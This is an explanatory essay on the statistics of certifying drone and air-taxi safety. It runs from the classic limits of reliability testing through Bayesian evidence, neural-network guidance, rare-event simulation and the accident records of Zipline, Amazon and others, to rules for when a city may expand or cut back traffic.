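Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with an allowed failure probability of 10^-9 during a ten-hour flight, or one failure every 10 billion hours on average. If ten copies are tested at once, the expected wait for a failure is 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is still 114 years.

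They then considered whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability had fallen from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs were fixed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs in the experiment, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

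Redundancy doesn't remove the problem, because experiments can't establish that program versions fail independently at extremely low failure rates. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli pointed out that if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions are independent. Experiments can disprove independence at ordinary failure rates, as Knight and Leveson's did.

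Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an assessor may believe after a quiet period. If the assessor starts with no opinion and treats all failure rates as equally plausible, the chance of a further t hours without a failure after T quiet hours is

T ÷ (T + t)

After a year without a crash, the city therefore has a 50% chance of one more crash-free year and a 9% chance of ten more. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the immediate trigger for their work was the requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours.

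Butler and Finelli assumed that nobody could afford to test more than about ten copies of an expensive system, but a large fleet puts many more copies into service. The example city's fleet would fly as many hours in about two months as one vehicle would in a century. Within several years, its service record could support a failure rate of 10^-7, but not 10^-9. That evidence would also come from flights over people, after the city had already accepted the risk.

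### Prior evidence, proofs and design rules

Engineers start with some knowledge of a vehicle's failure rate from its design, its test results and the record of similar vehicles. They can use Bayesian methods to turn this knowledge into a probability for each possible failure rate, then update those probabilities as flight hours accumulate.

A cautious version assumes as little as possible. Suppose that, before the first flight, an assessor is 90% sure that the crash rate is at most 10^-8. The least favorable assumption is that it is exactly 10^-8 in those cases and just above the limit of 10^-7 in the rest. After T hours without a crash, the probability that the fleet meets the limit is then at least

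0.9e^(−T/10^8) ÷ [0.9e^(−T/10^8) + 0.1e^(−T/10^7)]

Confidence reaches 95% after 8.3 million hours, or 1.6 years in the city instead of 5.9. If the assessor were only 50% sure at the start, it would take 6.4 years, slightly longer than the rule of three requires. For a limit of 10^-9, even an assessor who started out 90% confident in a rate of 10^-10 would have to wait 162 years.

The method is sound, but most of the final confidence comes from the initial judgment. An assessor who is 90% sure needs to explain why, and a design that has passed every review may still contain an error.

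Proofs can provide better initial evidence for simple parts. In the Simplex arrangement, engineers might prove that the monitor always hands over control when the vehicle tilts beyond a set angle. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that this requires planning from the start. Designers should limit the number of interacting parts, and the system's reliability shouldn't depend on quantities that nobody can measure.

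A proof only covers what the specification describes. It can show that a drone will stay inside its planned route, but not that the route is clear of a crane that arrived that morning. Testing can establish some of the remaining quantities. To show that a monitor catches at least 99% of dangerous failures, engineers need to test it on about 300 realistic failures with no misses, or 3,000 for 99.9%. Showing that a backup works 99.9% of the time also takes about 3,000 successful trials, which is feasible because each trial can be short.

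For most flight software, regulators rely on development rules instead of a measured failure rate. The main aviation software standard, DO-178C, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the number of defects found. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's reason, which is that these methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed." The standard instead requires developers to trace each requirement to code and tests. Following such rules is probably the best available approach for conventional software, but it doesn't produce a failure rate that a city could multiply by its flight hours.

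### What regulators ask of neural networks

Development rules are harder to apply to neural networks, because no line of code corresponds to a requirement such as "recognize a crane." EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning therefore concentrates on data and operating conditions. Developers should define the conditions in which the network will work, show that the training data represent them, and test the network on separate data. They should also check that small changes in the input don't cause large errors, and monitor whether the network is still operating in the defined conditions.

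EASA's guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, but EASA left more autonomous systems, such as the software of a pilotless air taxi, for later. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes networks that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. It proposes starting with low-risk uses and extending existing safety methods step by step. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, so following it would not by itself get an air taxi approved.

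Test data alone can't show that the error rate is low enough. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If one wrong image could cause a crash, a limit of 10^-7 per hour would allow about three dangerous errors per trillion images. Testing a million independent images without an error supports only a limit of about three errors per million, which is about a million times too high. In practice, an error in one image rarely matters because another image follows a tenth of a second later. The dangerous errors are those that persist, such as failing to recognize a thin cable from any angle, and testing thousands of similar images adds little evidence about them.

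### Simulating rare events

Simulation can produce far more encounters than real traffic, but direct simulation is also slow when collisions are rare. Estimating a collision probability of one in a million to within about 10% takes around 100 million runs, enough to produce about 100 collisions.

Importance sampling makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Take two air taxis in neighboring layers 37.5 m apart, each with a typical height error of 5 m. They overlap vertically in about one crossing out of 1.9 million. The calculation has four steps:

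1. Describe the difference between their height errors. It follows a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 7.1 m.
2. Draw differences from a shifted distribution with an average of 34.5 m, where the air taxis begin to overlap.
3. Give each overlap a weight equal to its probability density under the real distribution divided by its density under the shifted one.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of draws.

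With 1,000 draws, the typical error is about 7%. Direct simulation would need more than 300 million crossings to do as well.

Another method, called splitting, suits encounters that develop over time. The researcher simulates many encounters and saves those in which the vehicles come within, say, 500 m. The researcher then restarts each saved encounter several times with different gusts and sensor errors, saves the cases that come within 150 m, and repeats this at shorter distances until some vehicles collide. If a tenth of the runs pass each of six stages, the collision probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million. With 10,000 runs per stage, the researcher needs only 60,000 partial runs for an estimate with a typical error of about 7%.

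Both methods rely on a model of the vehicles and their surroundings. They are useful for comparing designs and finding which errors matter most, but a precise result can still be wrong if the model is wrong, and running more simulation draws doesn't fix that. For example, if each air taxi's height errors are ten times larger than usual for a thousandth of the time, the air taxis overlap in about one crossing out of 14,000, more than 130 times as often as the simulation predicted.

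A model can also leave out a cause of failure entirely. Two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed during tests in Oregon in December 2024, after their laser sensors misread rain as the ground and the drones shut off their propellers at more than 200 feet. According to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025), investigators found that a software update had made the sensors more sensitive to rain. A simulation based on how the sensors behaved before the update would not have produced these crashes, however many times it was run.

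Researchers can test a collision model against more common events, such as losses of separation. If the model predicts 20 of these a month and the city records 60, its collision estimate is probably wrong too. A match is a useful check, but rare failures may still have causes that never appear in ordinary traffic.

### The record of delivery drones

Zipline has published the most useful figures. In slides for an aviation conference in May 2026, Zipline (2026) reported more than 2.3 million flights with no injuries or deaths. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate is about 1.3 per million flights. Zipline's *Safety Facts* page reports more than 130 million miles without a serious injury. Assuming an average speed of 60 miles an hour, that is about 2.2 million flight hours, and the same rule gives an upper bound of about 1.4 × 10^-6 serious injuries per flight hour.

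The drones' record is good, but too short to show that they meet the city's limit of 2 × 10^-7 deaths on the ground per flight hour. Showing that would take 15 million flight hours without a death, about seven times as many as in the record. The record is also weak evidence about air taxis, which are much heavier.

In July, Zipline (2026) compared its 135 million miles "without a safety incident" with the same distance by car, which it said would cause more than 600 crashes, more than 100 injuries and at least one death. The comparison is convincing for injuries but much weaker for deaths, because a service as deadly per mile as American driving would have about a one-in-five chance of causing no deaths over that distance. For crashes, it depends on what counts as an incident. Zipline says its drones can come down by parachute if they can't resolve a fault, but it doesn't say how many times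 they have done so. That number would be more useful than another million miles without an injury, because it would show how often the drones fail.

Zipline's flights are also getting shorter. In January, Zipline reported 2 million deliveries and 125 million miles, an average of about 60 miles per delivery. By July, the totals had risen by about 500,000 deliveries and 10 million miles, or about 20 miles per additional delivery. Shorter trips mean more take-offs, landings and deliveries per flight hour, so the older miles are weaker evidence about the newer service.

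Amazon's accidents are better documented than its safe flights. On October 1, 2025, two of its MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The crane had arrived at 5:30 that morning and was up by 8:00, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. Federal accident investigators at the NTSB (2025) put the collisions at about 9:49 and 9:58. The crane operator had stopped work after the first and was still assessing the damage when the second drone hit. A battery caught fire, but nobody was hurt. Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day and planned to resume them the day after, according to Shepardson (2025), in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*.

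The MK30 that hit a garage in Michigan on November 20, 2026, had just made a delivery. It struck a fiber-optic cable while climbing away and lost a propeller, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable* (2026). Other early reports said it hit a power line, and the drone did end up tangled in power lines.

The Oregon, Arizona and Michigan events destroyed or damaged five drones. Calculating a crash rate would also require Amazon's flight hours for the same period. The five crashes shouldn't count as five independent events, because the two Arizona drones hit the same obstacle nine minutes apart and the two Oregon drones had the same sensor fault.

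### The record of air taxis

The best-known collision between electric passenger aircraft happened on September 16, 2025, when two flying cars made by the Chinese company XPeng hit each other while rehearsing a formation flight for an air show in Changchun. One landed safely and the other crashed and caught fire. At least one person aboard was injured, according to Unmanned Airspace's *XPENG AEROHT eVTOLs crash during airshow practice* (2025). The Independent's *Flying cars crash into each other mid-air in China* (2025) reported that the company blamed "insufficient spacing." Formation flights bring aircraft close together on purpose, so we can't use this collision to estimate the risk in ordinary traffic, but it does show that two aircraft can collide even when both operators know exactly where the other is supposed to be.

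Even if none of the nearly 100,000 flights by EHang's EH216 series had ended in a crash, the upper bound on the crash rate would be about one per 33,000 flights. At an assumed ten minutes per flight, that is 1.8 × 10^-4 crashes per flight hour, roughly 350 times the rate the example city needs.

The American trial program is even newer. According to AIN, the program's eight projects span 28 states, but its first uncrewed flights took place only in late August 2026. The FAA plans to base rules on what the teams learn. It should require every team to report flight hours, unplanned landings and losses of separation in the same format, because no one can calculate a failure rate from a list of successful demonstrations.

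### How many quiet years justify a doubling

Companies plan to grow much faster than this evidence accumulates. In July 2026, Zipline made a delivery about every 20 seconds, or about 4,300 a day. Zipline and Uber have a joint target of a million a day by 2029. To reach it, daily deliveries would have to double about eight times, or once every four or five months.

The example city could instead begin with a few air taxis and double the traffic only when its safety record supports the next increase. Past flight hours still count fully as evidence about single-vehicle crashes if the vehicles and their flights stay similar, but they count for less as evidence about collisions, because the collision risk per flight hour rises with traffic density.

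Suppose the city keeps 500 air taxis aloft for five years without a collision. The upper bound on the collision rate is then 3/5, or 0.6 a year. Doubling the traffic to 1,000 quadruples the collisions, so the bound rises to 2.4 a year. An operator who assumed that collisions rise in proportion to flight hours would put it at 1.2. An hour flown with 500 aloft therefore counts as only half an hour of collision evidence for a city with 1,000.

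Even this correction is too small if avoidance maneuvers cause further conflicts. With those included, going from 1,000 to 2,000 air taxis at random heights would give the avoidance system about 22 times as many conflicts to handle, rather than four times as many.

The table shows how long the city would have to wait before each doubling. It allows 2.5 crashes a year, which would use up the limit of one death. It also allows one collision every four years. The bottom two rows use losses of separation as a warning sign.

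| Event that must not occur | Years before the first doubling | Years before each later doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Single-vehicle crash | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Collision | 48 | 36 |
| Loss of separation, if 1 in 10 leads to a collision | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Loss of separation, if 1 in 100 leads to a collision | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Later doublings of the fleet take less time because earlier flights still provide some evidence. The time needed to show that crashes and collisions are rare enough doesn't depend on the size of the fleet. A larger fleet collects flight hours faster, but it also needs a lower crash rate to stay within the same yearly limit.

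Waiting for collisions is impractical, so the city also has to count less serious events, which should include losses of separation, last-moment avoidance maneuvers, flights that leave their plans, and emergency landings. The weakness of this approach is that the city must assume what share of losses of separation lead to a collision. That share can change with traffic, and a tenfold error in it changes the wait tenfold. The city should therefore start with the cautious value and lower it only if measured distances between vehicles justify that.

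The city could also test the next density before allowing it everywhere. If 250 air taxis fly without passengers over empty land, in a quarter as much airspace as the city has, each one meets others as often as it would among 1,000 over the whole city. A few weeks of testing would reveal common problems with collision avoidance, but not rare ones.

### When to stop or go back

Operators shouldn't restart the count of hours after each crash and wait for a long enough crash-free period, because even a fleet exactly at the city's limit would eventually have one by luck, after 7.6 years on average at full traffic. The calculation has to include every crash since the vehicles last changed substantially. One crash raises the required hours by 58%.

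The city can set thresholds in advance for common warning signs. If it expects two losses of separation a month, it might halt growth when it records six in one month. At the expected rate, that would happen by chance in 1.7% of months, or about once every five years. If the true rate tripled to six a month, the city would have a 55% chance of reaching the threshold in the first month.

After a collision, the city should reduce traffic to the previous level, not just stop increasing it, until investigators understand the cause, because halving the traffic cuts expected collisions to a quarter. If two vehicles fail in the same way within a short time, the city should ground every vehicle that shares the suspect part or software.

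After any crash, the traffic service should immediately close the surrounding airspace, without waiting for an investigation. It should also reroute vehicles already on their way, because stopping departures alone may not prevent a second crash. In Tolleson, nine minutes passed between the two collisions, almost as long as one of the city's air taxi flights.

The Oregon crashes show that a software update can add a failure that earlier flights gave no sign of. Ignoring updates would therefore give too much credit to old flights, but treating every updated vehicle as new would leave a fleet permanently at its first stage. A reasonable compromise is to keep the old record for parts that the update can't affect and start a new one for the rest. Operators who can't show which parts are unaffected should restart the whole record.
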